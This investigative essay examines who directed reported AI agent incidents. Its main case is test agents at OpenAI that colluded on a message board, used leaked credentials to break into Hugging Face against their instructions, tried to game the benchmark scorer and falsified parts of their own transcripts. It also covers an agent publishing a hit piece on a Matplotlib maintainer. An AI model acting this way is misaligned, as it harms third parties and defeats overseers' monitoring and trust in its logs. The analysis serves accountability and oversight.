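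On 8 July, agents found a new way to exchange messages, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood why the message board mattered. Staff seem to have treated each warning as a problem inside OpenAI's research network, and nobody connected it with possible victims elsewhere.

The same report describes two earlier visits to Hugging Face. On 13 May, an agent that needed a missing file searched the site because it had reasoned that the exercise probably came from there. On 26 May, other agents created a repository there with access keys whose owners had accidentally exposed them. OpenAI has no evidence that the second episode is connected with the July intrusion. If the two are unconnected, agents on separate jobs chose the same company independently. Hugging Face hosts so many AI datasets that it is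 an obvious place to look for test material, so the agents could have chosen it without human direction.

### The credential match

After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, which suggests that OpenAI saw itself as a possible victim. OpenAI dates this enquiry to 17 July, but Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates it to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

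At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool reported unusual account activity on the research network. Agents were attacking the company's own systems. Staff linked the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test that afternoon, but they saw no connection with Hugging Face, which had locked the agents out six days earlier. The attack on OpenAI's systems was separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, but without it the company might have had no reason to search its records and discover the link.

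On 20 July, responders searched files that the agents had stored in an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They found Hugging Face credentials and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion into its systems.

Two matching credentials are not conclusive, because agents had collected several keys that anyone could have found online, and two unrelated intruders can pick up the same key. OpenAI writes only that the match made it "possible" that the companies were investigating the same incident. The case became much stronger with two further matches, the name of OpenAI's internal server and the same Organization 1 account, which Hugging Face's investigation had also found. An unrelated intruder is very unlikely to have left all of these traces.

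Hugging Face's own evidence included a server name that pointed to OpenAI, though OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed it. The name alone was ambiguous, because an outside attacker could have broken into OpenAI and relayed the traffic through its server. Only OpenAI could establish that its own agents had been using the server. The match showed whose agents they were, but not yet whether anyone at OpenAI had sent them.

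### Hugging Face's reconstruction and its corrections

Hugging Face published its detailed timeline on 27 July. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach writes that the public account changed because the evidence had. The first notice mentioned limited datasets and credentials, and the second added a timeline, a count of actions and details of the customer content involved. Dubach defends the first notice's caution, which seems right because the company was still assessing the effects on customers.

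The July account described the intruder as a single agent, but later records showed hundreds. According to Shivam, Hugging Face reported that the only customer content the intruder had accessed was a set of ExploitGym solutions in five datasets. In August, OpenAI also listed a private 731-megabyte file from another security benchmark, CyberGym, which an agent had taken from a user's account.

Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Every destructive command it sent to the company's cloud systems was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. The dry runs suggest autonomous operation, but a human intruder might also use them to find out quietly what a stolen key permits. The observation also covers only destructive commands. According to OpenAI's report, agents created new workloads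 on Hugging Face's machines and modified a private code repository, although the change never reached the live service.

OpenAI's transcripts show a reason for the caution in at least one case. An agent had a key that could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It wrote in its reasoning that doing so would be a huge ethical risk and outside the task. It left the machines alone but kept using other stolen credentials.

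### What the agents' records showed

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as a separate report by METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist had spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the main message board.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each meant to work in isolation. METR found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

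The records include evidence that Hugging Face could not have found in its logs. The agents' instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw in the program they had to attack, and one agent's reasoning reads "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The records also show how the agents came to target Hugging Face. On the morning of 9 July, the agent that had started the message board came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might hold useful information, and asked the others for credentials. Another agent found working ones the next day. On 11 July, after that agent had got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in.

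Many agents worked on assignments from other agents, but those assignments trace back to an agent's question on the message board and, before that, to a test prompt. METR reports no human message in between. This is much better evidence that no person directed the attack than anything in a victim's log, which would look the same whether the orders came from a person or another agent.

METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it received. A log that an AI can alter does not prove what the AI did unless a record it cannot alter agrees. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received. Outside records of the attack exist, including Hugging Face's own logs and the files described by SC World, which a security vendor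 collected independently.

There is no such outside record of where the intent came from. OpenAI supplied the transcripts, set the dates that the investigators could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where it says so. To test whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts were missing small parts, so they estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity there.

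They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read it. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. This seriously weakens claims about how the agents reasoned. It matters less for the finding that no human chose Hugging Face, which rests on the prompts and a traceable sequence of messages.

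Evidence of intent had been accumulating in OpenAI's systems since at least 9 July, eleven days before the match, but nobody was watching for it. OpenAI has since expanded its automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning. It estimates, with hindsight, that the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Someone would still have had to act on the alert, which had not happened in June.

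### Stealing the answers or studying the scorer

In July, both companies explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. Schneier on Security quotes Hugging Face's belief that the agent meant to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge on its own". This was a natural reading, since the intruder had opened datasets containing solutions.

METR and Redwood concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn about the scorer, the software that marks the test. Within about four hours of the first message on the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. That was more than two days before the break-in, so they had little need to steal answers. In their reasoning, the agents treated the scorer as the obstacle because they assumed it would also check how an agent had got its answer and fail those that had cheated. As METR understands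 it, OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had.

METR also had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour.

| Reason for joining | Mentioned by | Main reason for |
|---|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 of 100 | About 60% |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 of 100 | About 30% |

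These figures are weaker evidence than the order of events. Nearly all the agents mentioned both reasons, so the ranking depends on an AI's opinion about which came first, and the investigators had no time to check its work closely. The agents' written reasoning may also leave out some of what caused their behaviour. However, METR noticed that the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even while trying to hide evidence of cheating from the scorer.

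OpenAI's report, published the same day, still describes the models as trying to find or steal solutions. METR had not seen that report before publishing, so neither was replying to the other. Whether the attack succeeded depends on which account is right. OpenAI writes that the group of agents "successfully completed its objectives", which is plausible if they were after solutions, because they did reach some. On METR's account, they found little of use about the scorer, and this was one reason the attack lost momentum.

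Both reports trace the behaviour to tasks the agents could not do. In OpenAI's version of the test, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks. The revised motive changes the explanation of the attack but not the case's place on the grid, because in both accounts no person chose Hugging Face as the target.

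### The signs that experts had forecast

The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed for the Arcadia Impact study, published a few weeks earlier, had suggested several signs that an attacker is an autonomous AI.

| Forecast sign | What happened | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Great skill in pursuit of a trivial goal | The agents broke into a company to pass a test | Hugging Face saw the skill, and OpenAI had the records of the goal |
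| Far more effort than the goal needs | Most of the 17,600 actions failed, and the agents already had the answers | Hugging Face saw the failures, and OpenAI had the records of the answers |
| No purchases on criminal markets | The agents used keys that people had exposed online | Both companies |
| Human working hours as a disguise | The attack was busiest on a Saturday and ran through several nights | Hugging Face |
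| Repairing the flaw to keep others out | Hugging Face had to close the flaws itself | Hugging Face |

The first two forecasts did well, but both depend on knowing the goal, which Hugging Face could only guess. The third matches what happened but proves little, since human intruders also use exposed keys. The last two, each suggested by one expert, failed, but neither has had a fair test. These agents were trying to pass an exam, and they showed little concern in their reasoning with hiding from people.

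The most distinctive feature of the case was hundreds of agents dividing up work and asking each other for help. Their main message board was on OpenAI's server, so Hugging Face saw the results of the coordination but not the messages.

The victim could not see why the attack stopped when it did. The uploads that the vendor recorded lasted about as long as one working shift and stopped at 01:38 UTC on Sunday 12 July. METR found that a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped running at about 01:30 that night. Because so many stopped at once, the investigators think something outside the agents ended their runs, but they do not know what.

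## How can claims about AI agents that post in public be checked?

METR's investigators could read the prompts and messages behind the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI gave them access. Outsiders rarely have such access to AI agents that post on social media, blogs or code-sharing sites. Anyone can read what the account publishes, but usually only the operator knows who wrote the instructions, who approved the posts and who else has the passwords. A claim that such an account is autonomous therefore rests at first on the operator's word or somebody else's guess.

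### Truth Terminal

Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, started the Truth Terminal account on X in 2024. According to Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in Bitcoin*, it was an art project meant to provoke debate about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in people's interest. The bot's training data included 9,000 messages that two Claude 3 Opus chatbots had exchanged without supervision in an earlier experiment, Infinite Backrooms. *Billionaire Marc Andreessen Gives An Artificial Intelligence LLM $50,000* (Walker, 2024) adds that the data appeared to include internet posts, memes and Ayrey's own writings. Before the bot posted anything, Ayrey had therefore influenced what it would talk about.

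The bot ran on a version of Llama 3 70B that Ayrey had trained further, according to ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000*. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so Ayrey could have run the bot without any model company receiving its prompts. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* describes the account as using models such as Claude along with other integrations. The two descriptions are compatible if Claude only supplied training material. If Claude also helped to write posts, Anthropic would have received some of the prompts.

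ChainCatcher also reports that, around the time of the donation, the model wrote all the posts and its developer reviewed them and chose which to publish. In Feng and colleagues' terms he was an approver, and because every post had to wait for his approval, R was 1 for publishing.

A person who chooses which of a model's drafts to publish can change how the account comes across without editing any of them. Suppose a model writes 200 drafts, four of which ask for money or freedom, and the person publishes ten, including those four. These requests make up 2% of the drafts but 40% of the published posts, so followers would see an account that often asks for money or freedom, although the model rarely did.

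On 9 July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address that the account had posted. According to International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding*, the bot had asked for its own processor, $10,000 to $15,000 for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security. Andreessen accepted the terms, and Ayrey confirmed that the grant had arrived. In a later conversation, published in ChainCatcher's *a16z Talks GOAT*, Andreessen described small research grants that his firm gives to people exploring new ideas. By that description he was funding Ayrey's project, which is less remarkable than giving money to an independent machine.

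The bot had also announced plans to launch a cryptocurrency token. That autumn a token called GOAT appeared on Pump.fun, a website for creating joke currencies called meme coins, and Truth Terminal endorsed it. Several claims then circulated together.

| Claim | Who made it | How well it stands up |
|---|---|---|
| The bot is semi-autonomous and often relies on human discretion | Ayrey, according to Protos | Fairly well, since the admission makes his project less impressive |
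| Neither Ayrey nor the bot created GOAT | Ayrey, according to Protos | Fairly well, for the same reason |
| The bot is autonomous | Walker, who also calls it "supposedly autonomous" | Poorly, if a person chose the posts |
| GOAT was an AI-created coin | Crypto traders | Poorly, since Ayrey denied it |
| The AI turned $50,000 into millions | The headline on ChainCatcher's interview | Poorly as a claim about skill, because a wallet can grow without any decision by its owner |

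The bot may still have inspired GOAT, because it had talked publicly about launching a coin months earlier, and anyone could have read that and made one.

It is harder to say whether Ayrey approved the endorsement, the post that mattered most to traders. A reader's correction submitted on X on 20 October, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), said that the bot wrote its own content and its human creator curated and posted it. But the correction cites press articles, at least two of them about the July donation, so it is weak evidence of what happened in October. Ayrey also admitted that the bot "often" relies on human discretion, so some posts may have gone out unchecked. Only a record of that draft and its approval would settle the question.

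Index.vn puts the wallet's later value at $40 million, 800 times the original donation. The growth doesn't show that the bot invested well, because anyone can send tokens to a public address, and tokens already there can rise in price. The address also doesn't show who held the private key, the secret code needed to spend the money. The public ledger records each transfer but not who authorised it. Since Ayrey managed the account, he probably held the key or shared it with someone he trusted. Whoever holds a key can prove it by signing a message, but the signature would look the same whether a person or a program produced it.

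Ayrey has since talked about setting up a non-profit foundation around the bot. A foundation could become the wallet's legal owner while the same people still approve the posts and can sign transfers. Anyone who claims that the bot has become more independent would need new evidence about who approves its posts and who can sign its transfers.

### The attack on a Matplotlib maintainer

Nobody knew who ran the MJ Rathbun account, unlike Truth Terminal, whose curator was known from the start. In February 2026 the account offered a small speed improvement to Matplotlib, free software that many programmers use to draw charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the project requires a human in the loop for new code and he had set the task aside for beginners to learn from. The account's blog then carried a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice and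 gatekeeping, partly based on invented details, and later an apology.

Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, weighs three explanations and gives his own odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the post without instruction or review | 75% | Long unbroken activity, fast research and writing, an AI style, the operator's statement, no further attacks |
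| The operator ordered or approved it | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could have sent messages throughout, waited six days to come forward and published no logs |
| There was no agent, and a person wrote the post or prompted a chatbot for it | 5% | No such attack had happened before, and people had posed as bots on Moltbook |

Shambaugh's strongest evidence is against the third explanation. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The code request, the attack and the apology all came during that time. One person couldn't have done all this by hand. However, the attack came only eight hours in, when a person could still have been awake and directing the agent. Shambaugh also judged that the research and the long posts came too quickly for manual work, but an agent writes just as fast when someone has told it what to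 write.

Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day. Much of that activity was a response to other people, so he thought the results reflected American users' habits more than the agent's.

For the third explanation, he cites an estimate that 54% of activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as bots. The figure seems to come from Li's study, where it was a share of the accounts Li could score, not of all activity. This evidence is therefore weaker than he suggests, and 5% may be too high.

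The choice between the first two explanations depends largely on the account of the operator, who came forward anonymously. The operator described running the agent with OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent checked for replies on a schedule and wrote a blog so the operator could follow its work. When it reported a comment, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". By this account, the agent had sometimes asked for direction and the operator had told it to stop.

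The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post beforehand. But the operator's statement, as Shambaugh reproduces it, includes the sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which taken literally is an admission of directing the agent. The sentence comes between two denials, so the operator probably left out the word "not", but an investigator should have asked whether that was the case.

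Before the operator came forward, Gizmodo inferred in *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* that a careless person had directed the agent to churn out hyperbolic posts. It based this on an earlier post on the blog, "Today's Topic", which was a template with blanks for an insight and an interesting finding. The operator's statement partly confirms the inference, since it includes an instruction to blog frequently. But that instruction did not tell the agent to attack Shambaugh, just as OpenAI's request for complex attack paths did not name Hugging Face.

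The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file where OpenClaw stores an agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down, to call things out, to support free speech and not to be an asshole. It did not name a target or include any instruction to retaliate. Shambaugh found it remarkably tame, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards.

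Both the operator and the agent could edit this file. Spelling mistakes in some lines suggest a human writer, while other lines look like AI prose. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added or changed. If the operator wrote them, the agent's combativeness was a fairly predictable result. If the agent added them over many sessions, the operator was mainly at fault for not supervising it. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere in between. He had asked for the file's history, which could have shown who wrote the lines, but the operator supplied only one version.

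Some of the other evidence for the first explanation is weak. In a comment on GitHub, the agent wrote that its operator had given it corrective guidance only after the incident. Shambaugh at first warned against relying on this comment, because the agent also seemed to claim that it had deployed itself, but he later listed it as evidence of autonomy. The operator's posts use curly apostrophes and the agent's use straight ones, which suggests that different writers or programs produced them, but anyone could create this difference deliberately.

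Shambaugh also considered a profit motive. Someone created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within one or two hours of the story spreading on the forum Hacker News. He thinks unconnected opportunists were more likely responsible than the operator, who could hardly have counted on a rejected code change becoming news.

The operator's ability to publish on the agent's blog shows control of the account but not that the story is true. The best evidence would be the session transcripts that OpenClaw normally saves, which the operator could have published along with the personality file. Model providers may also have had copies of the relevant prompts. The operator switched between several companies' models so that none could see everything the agent was doing, but the request that produced the attack probably included any recent order from the operator, so one company may have received it. These records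 may be gone unless someone preserved them.

The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and never explained why. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* still describes the attack as "allegedly" carried out by the agent and lists the agent's deployer as unknown, which is about as much as outsiders can establish.

### Nate's shopping app

Documents from inside an operation can show how much of it is automated when outside observers can only guess. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York announced an indictment of the founder of Nate, a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete online purchases. According to the prosecutors, he had told investors that the app's automation rate was above 90%, when it was effectively zero and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the orders by hand.

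The Nate indictment is only an accusation, but it is useful because it concerns something a company can count, the share of orders completed without a person. Customers saw only that their order had gone through. Nate's software made purchases rather than public posts, so the equivalent figure for a public account would be the share of posts published before any person had read them.

### Questions to ask about a public agent

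Checking a claim starts with finding out who can edit the agent's instructions. For Truth Terminal, this includes who chose the training material, which can shape a bot as much as a prompt does. A dated history of changes to the instructions is much better evidence than a single file, because an operator who shares one file can choose which version to show.

Investigators should then ask who approves output, and whether that happens before or after publication. They need the answer for the post in dispute, not just the general policy, and preferably the drafts that the operator rejected.

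An agent may have its own wallet and passwords, but if they are stored on a machine the operator administers, the operator can use them too. The agent would have sole control only if no person had access to the machine or copies of the wallet key and passwords.

Another check is to find out who can stop the agent and what that person did the last time it caused trouble. MJ Rathbun's operator could read its messages and reply, so the six days of further activity were due to the operator's neglect or curiosity, not loss of control.

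Finally, investigators should ask which records outsiders can inspect and whether the operator could have altered them. Platform timestamps and public ledgers are harder for the operator to alter than a text file the operator posts on a blog.

| Question | Truth Terminal | MJ Rathbun |
|---|---|---|
| Who can edit the instructions? | Ayrey, who trained the model | The operator and the agent |
| Who approves output? | Ayrey, before publication in July 2024; uncertain for the GOAT endorsement | Nobody, according to the operator |
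| Who holds the keys and money? | Ayrey managed the account and probably had access to the wallet | The operator could post on the blog; no wallet is known |
| Who can stop it? | Ayrey, by publishing nothing | The operator, who left it running for six days |
| Which records can outsiders inspect? | Published posts and wallet transfers, but not rejected drafts | GitHub activity, the blog and one version of SOUL.md, but not the sessions |

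An operator who knows these questions can prepare for them, for example by writing a personality file after the event. Records from before an account attracted attention deserve more weight, because the operator had less reason to fake them. The GitHub activity around the Matplotlib request therefore deserves more weight than the operator's statement, but it shows only what the agent did in public, not what the operator told it.

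## Who gains from overstating or understating an AI's autonomy?

MJ Rathbun's operator had a good reason to say the agent acted alone, since the alternative was to admit ordering an attack on a volunteer. The description may still be true, but readers should consider that motive when judging it. Most published accounts of AI autonomy come from someone with a stake in the answer, and that stake can change with the circumstances.

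| Party | What a more autonomous AI offers them | What a less autonomous AI offers them |
|---|---|---|
| Security vendors | A new threat to sell protection against | Proof that their existing products are enough |
| AI developers reporting misuse | A model that looks powerful | Safeguards that skilled people had to trick |
| AI developers whose agents did harm | No employee who ordered it | A company that looks in control of its models |
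| Victims | An attacker nobody could have expected | A culprit for the police to pursue |
| Attackers | Someone or something else to blame | Credit for their own skill |
| Governments | A case for new rules, or a way to deny spying | A foreign state to accuse, or a case against new rules |
| Promoters of agents | Investors and followers | Customers who want a person in charge |

### Security vendors

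In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had found the first known AI-powered ransomware, a type of program that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. ESET named it PromptLock. According to ESET's *First known AI-powered ransomware uncovered* (2025), the program contained fixed prompts for an openly published OpenAI model, which wrote short scripts to list the victim's files, inspect them, copy some out and encrypt them. An ESET press release (2025) said that PromptLock decided autonomously whether to steal or encrypt data, but whoever wrote the prompts had set the goal in advance.

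Researchers at New York University had written the ransomware. They had uploaded their prototype to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files, and ESET found it there without knowing where it came from, Infosecurity Magazine reported. ESET discovered the mistake two days after the announcement, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. ESET published its correction on 3 September, a week after the press release.

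ESET conceded PromptLock's academic origin but maintained that its samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware. That is defensible only if malware can count as ransomware before any criminal has used it on a victim. ESET had said from the start that it had not seen PromptLock in real attacks and thought it was a proof of concept. The headline claim spread more widely than this caveat, and Tom's Hardware's *AI-powered PromptLocker ransomware is just an NYU research project* said that ESET had claimed to find it "in the wild".

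The university also stood to gain from a dramatic account, and it promoted the prototype as able to carry out complete attacks autonomously. Its warning has proved more accurate than ESET's headline. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* reports that Google later found attackers using malware that relied on language models.

The April 2025 working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) made a more misleading claim when it linked 80.83% of ransomware attacks to groups that used AI. Two of its four authors belonged to a cybersecurity programme at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, which sells AI-based software for measuring cyber risk. The paper recommends adopting AI in cyber risk management and cites Safe Security's blog.

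The percentage is 2,272 attacks divided by 2,811. The 2,272 are all the 2024 attacks by eight groups that the paper labels as AI users. All 815 attacks by the group LockBit are therefore included, whether or not anyone found evidence of AI in them. The paper calls the 2,811 the total of recorded ransomware events, but it is exactly the number of 2024 attacks by the ten groups in another of its tables. The other two groups, Play and Medusa, carried out the remaining 539. The figure therefore shows only that eight of ten selected groups carried out 81% of the ten groups' attacks. Since the table of ten groups describes them all as associated with AI, the same method could have produced 100%.

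The evidence for the labels was also poor. For four of the eight groups, which together carried out three-quarters of the 2,272 attacks, the table cites only advisories from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. None of those advisories mentions AI, according to *Security community slams MIT-linked report claiming AI powers 80% of ransomware* (Gooding, 2025). For the group Akira, the table cites an article warning that the group was "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, which can't show that AI played a part in the group's 314 attacks the year before.

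By September, Sivesind (2025) was telling security professionals in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the attacks and that the statistic rested on comprehensive, real-world data. MIT withdrew the paper that autumn after researchers ridiculed it. Siegel replied that AI use in ransomware is increasing and "we should find a way to measure it" (quoted in TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, 2025). Both points may be right, but calling for a way to measure AI use is an odd defence of a paper that had reported a measurement to two decimal places.

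Vendors can also benefit from debunking such claims. Gooding's article appeared on the blog of Socket, another security company, and discrediting a rival's figure is good publicity with sceptical customers. She also criticised a survey, sponsored by CrowdStrike, in which 38% of security chiefs named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. The analyst Harlan Carvey said that such surveys measure what security leaders fear rather than what happens in incidents.

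### AI developers reporting misuse

Jones (2025) argued in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing* that Anthropic's November 2025 report on the espionage campaign was good for business. The hackers had chosen Claude over Chinese models such as DeepSeek, which made Claude look like the better product, and reporting the misuse strengthened Anthropic's reputation for openness. Anthropic praises its own "sophisticated safety and security measures" in the report's first sentence.

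Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went further. The Stack quotes him accusing Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to frighten people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest too, because Meta published its Llama models openly and such rules would have hurt it. Neither company's interest is evidence of how much of the work Claude did.

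Anthropic's past statements are a better reason for caution. In a 2024 post, its head of security, Jason Clinton, claimed that its Opus model could find complex security flaws with "trivial prompting". According to The Stack, the researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw in Clinton's example and the fix. Clinton replied that he had written the post for a broad, non-expert audience.

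Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, answered some of the criticism of the espionage report in an interview with CyberScoop. He described the operation as "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and said that people had done the hardest part, building the framework. He added that Anthropic had shared indicators of compromise privately with companies and research labs. These are useful concessions, but they appeared in a trade publication after the story had spread. Klein also estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, a claim that promotes the model.

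Disclosure is also risky for a developer. Jones cites research suggesting that scandals damage a company's image and that vague or repeated disclosures can make consumers sceptical. A developer that says its model ran an attack also admits that its safeguards failed, so it has a reason to stress how cleverly people deceived the model.

Some of the disagreement was about labels. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa doubted the 90% figure and described a "hybrid model" in which people supervised the critical decisions, which is close to Klein's description. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought the autonomy was probably overstated but still saw reason for concern, because off-the-shelf AI tools make espionage easier.

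### AI developers whose own agents did harm

OpenAI's July 2026 announcement about Hugging Face both embarrassed and flattered the company. In it, OpenAI admitted that its models had escaped a test and described one of them as "even more capable" than its newest product. Cools, the social scientist who blamed human decisions for the attack, told The Korea Times that presenting the AI as acting on its own attributed to it human qualities it lacked and drew some of the criticism away from OpenAI.

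Shea-Blymyer, who stressed the agents' independence, compared the test to telling a student to do bad things, locking the student in a room and leaving for the weekend. The comparison does little to excuse the people who set up the test. He and Cools disagreed much more about how to describe the agents than about whether people had been careless.

Critics can reasonably say the wording shifts blame, but that doesn't undermine the factual claim. METR and Redwood later read the agents' records and found no human message directing the attack. The best available evidence supports OpenAI's account of who chose the target, though that account was also convenient for the company.

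In *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Richard Werner, a consultant at the security company Trend Micro, accepts that the AI acted on its own but calls this irrelevant to responsibility. He argues that nobody would accept it as an excuse from a bank whose fraud-detection software froze every customer's account. He holds the AI's developer accountable for building a system that can act autonomously, testing it with reduced constraints, and failing to contain it. His warning that defences built around human attackers won't hold up is convenient for a security vendor, but his argument about responsibility doesn't depend on it.

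A company that admits it lost control of an AI also invites questions it may be unable to answer. After security incidents at Anthropic, US congressman Greg Casar pressed the company in 2026 to say what it still did not know about each one and whether it would guarantee that they would not happen again. A developer in that position may prefer to blame a faulty setting or an employee's mistake, which sounds easier to fix than a model that behaves unpredictably.

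### Victims and governments

A company that has lost data looks less negligent if its attacker was of a new kind. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, described "an attack unlike anything we've seen before", while Werner points out that it began with a malicious dataset that exploited ordinary weaknesses in data processing. Both accounts can be true, since a new kind of agent may have exploited familiar weaknesses.

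Hugging Face also promotes open-source AI, and its co-founder Thomas Wolf used the intrusion to argue that defenders need wide access to such models. Commercial models had refused to analyse the company's attack log, which gave it a concrete reason for this view. It is less clear whether the company gained from describing the intrusion as autonomous, because police can do more if there is a human culprit.

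Governments that want to punish a foreign state need a person to have ordered the attack. The accused state has the opposite interest, and if denial became implausible, it could call the attack an accident by a runaway agent. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* reports China's general denial in the Anthropic case, in which a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the country does not support hacking. At home, a government that wants to regulate AI can use an alarming case, while one that wants rapid growth has reason to blame careless users.

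### "The AI did it"

An individual who blames an AI often treats the question of who carried out an act as if it settled who chose the target. Suppose an employee tells an agent to get a competitor's price list, and the agent breaks into the competitor's server. The employee can truthfully say that the agent planned and carried out the break-in, but the employee chose the competitor. Some laws bar this excuse as a defence, but it may still persuade journalists, customers or an employer.

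An operator who says the AI acted on its own may be telling the truth, so investigators need the prompts and the agent's session records. An innocent operator usually has a strong reason to preserve and share them. Withholding them is suspicious but doesn't prove guilt, because they may contain passwords, private messages or something embarrassing but unrelated.

An operator may stay silent even if nobody ordered the harm. Coming forward means admitting they left an agent unsupervised, while staying anonymous can let the public blame a rogue machine. MJ Rathbun's operator waited six days to come forward, which is consistent with having ordered the harm or with fearing blame for leaving the agent unsupervised.

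A human intruder might also pose as an AI, because investigators who suspect a runaway test will look for a careless laboratory, not for someone with a grudge against the victim. An extortionist might frighten victims into paying by claiming to command an unstoppable AI. On Moltbook, people posed as bots apparently just for attention.

Other attackers may want observers to notice their AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that a Chinese state group could have used a private model, so the hackers in Anthropic's case probably wanted to be seen and to send Washington a message. This is speculation, and some evidence counts against it. The hackers lied to Claude to get past its safeguards, which makes little sense if they wanted Anthropic to catch them. Klein also told CyberScoop that the hackers mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off, which looks more like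 a routine job. They may have preferred Claude to the alternatives.

### Promoters of agents

Promoters benefit most directly from claiming autonomy, since it is often what they are selling. Prosecutors accuse Nate's founder of telling investors that software did work that people did by hand. Promoters have an incentive to understate autonomy when something goes wrong or a cautious customer asks who is in charge. A company can tell investors that its agents need no supervision and tell a bank that a person checks everything, and each may hear only its own version.

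### Testing a published claim

Four questions help to judge a claim about an AI's autonomy, whoever makes it.

| Claim | Who holds the raw evidence? | Have outsiders seen it? | Is it against the publisher's interest? | What happened after criticism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptLock is the first AI-powered ransomware | VirusTotal and ESET | Yes | No | The criminal threat became a prototype, but it did use AI |
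| AI-using groups carried out 80.83% of ransomware attacks | The paper's authors | Only the totals | No | MIT withdrew the paper |
| Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work | Anthropic | Not as far as is known | Partly | Anthropic corrected the request rate and kept the share |
| No person told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood, for six days | Partly | Outsiders disputed the motive but confirmed this point |

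Outside access affected how quickly errors came to light. ESET described PromptLock in detail and listed the fingerprints of seven files, and the prototype's creators came forward within days. The ransomware figure circulated for about six months, although anyone could have found the problem with its total by adding up a column in the paper. A claim may go uncorrected because it is sound or because nobody was able or willing to check it.

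Publishers can release some of their evidence without naming victims. The Stack contrasts Anthropic's report with one that the security company Volexity had published a month earlier. Volexity's report included indicators of compromise for a hacking group it believed was using language models. Volexity acknowledged that no single data point could prove this and based its assessment on the combined evidence, including nonsensical decisions and the campaign's tempo. Indicators of compromise help others recognise the attackers, but don't let them check how much of the work an AI did.

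A statement that goes against the speaker's interests deserves more trust than one that serves them, but a single report usually contains both. OpenAI's statement that no employee had chosen Hugging Face served its interests, so it needed outside confirmation more than the company's damaging disclosure that its staff had let a test continue after warnings.

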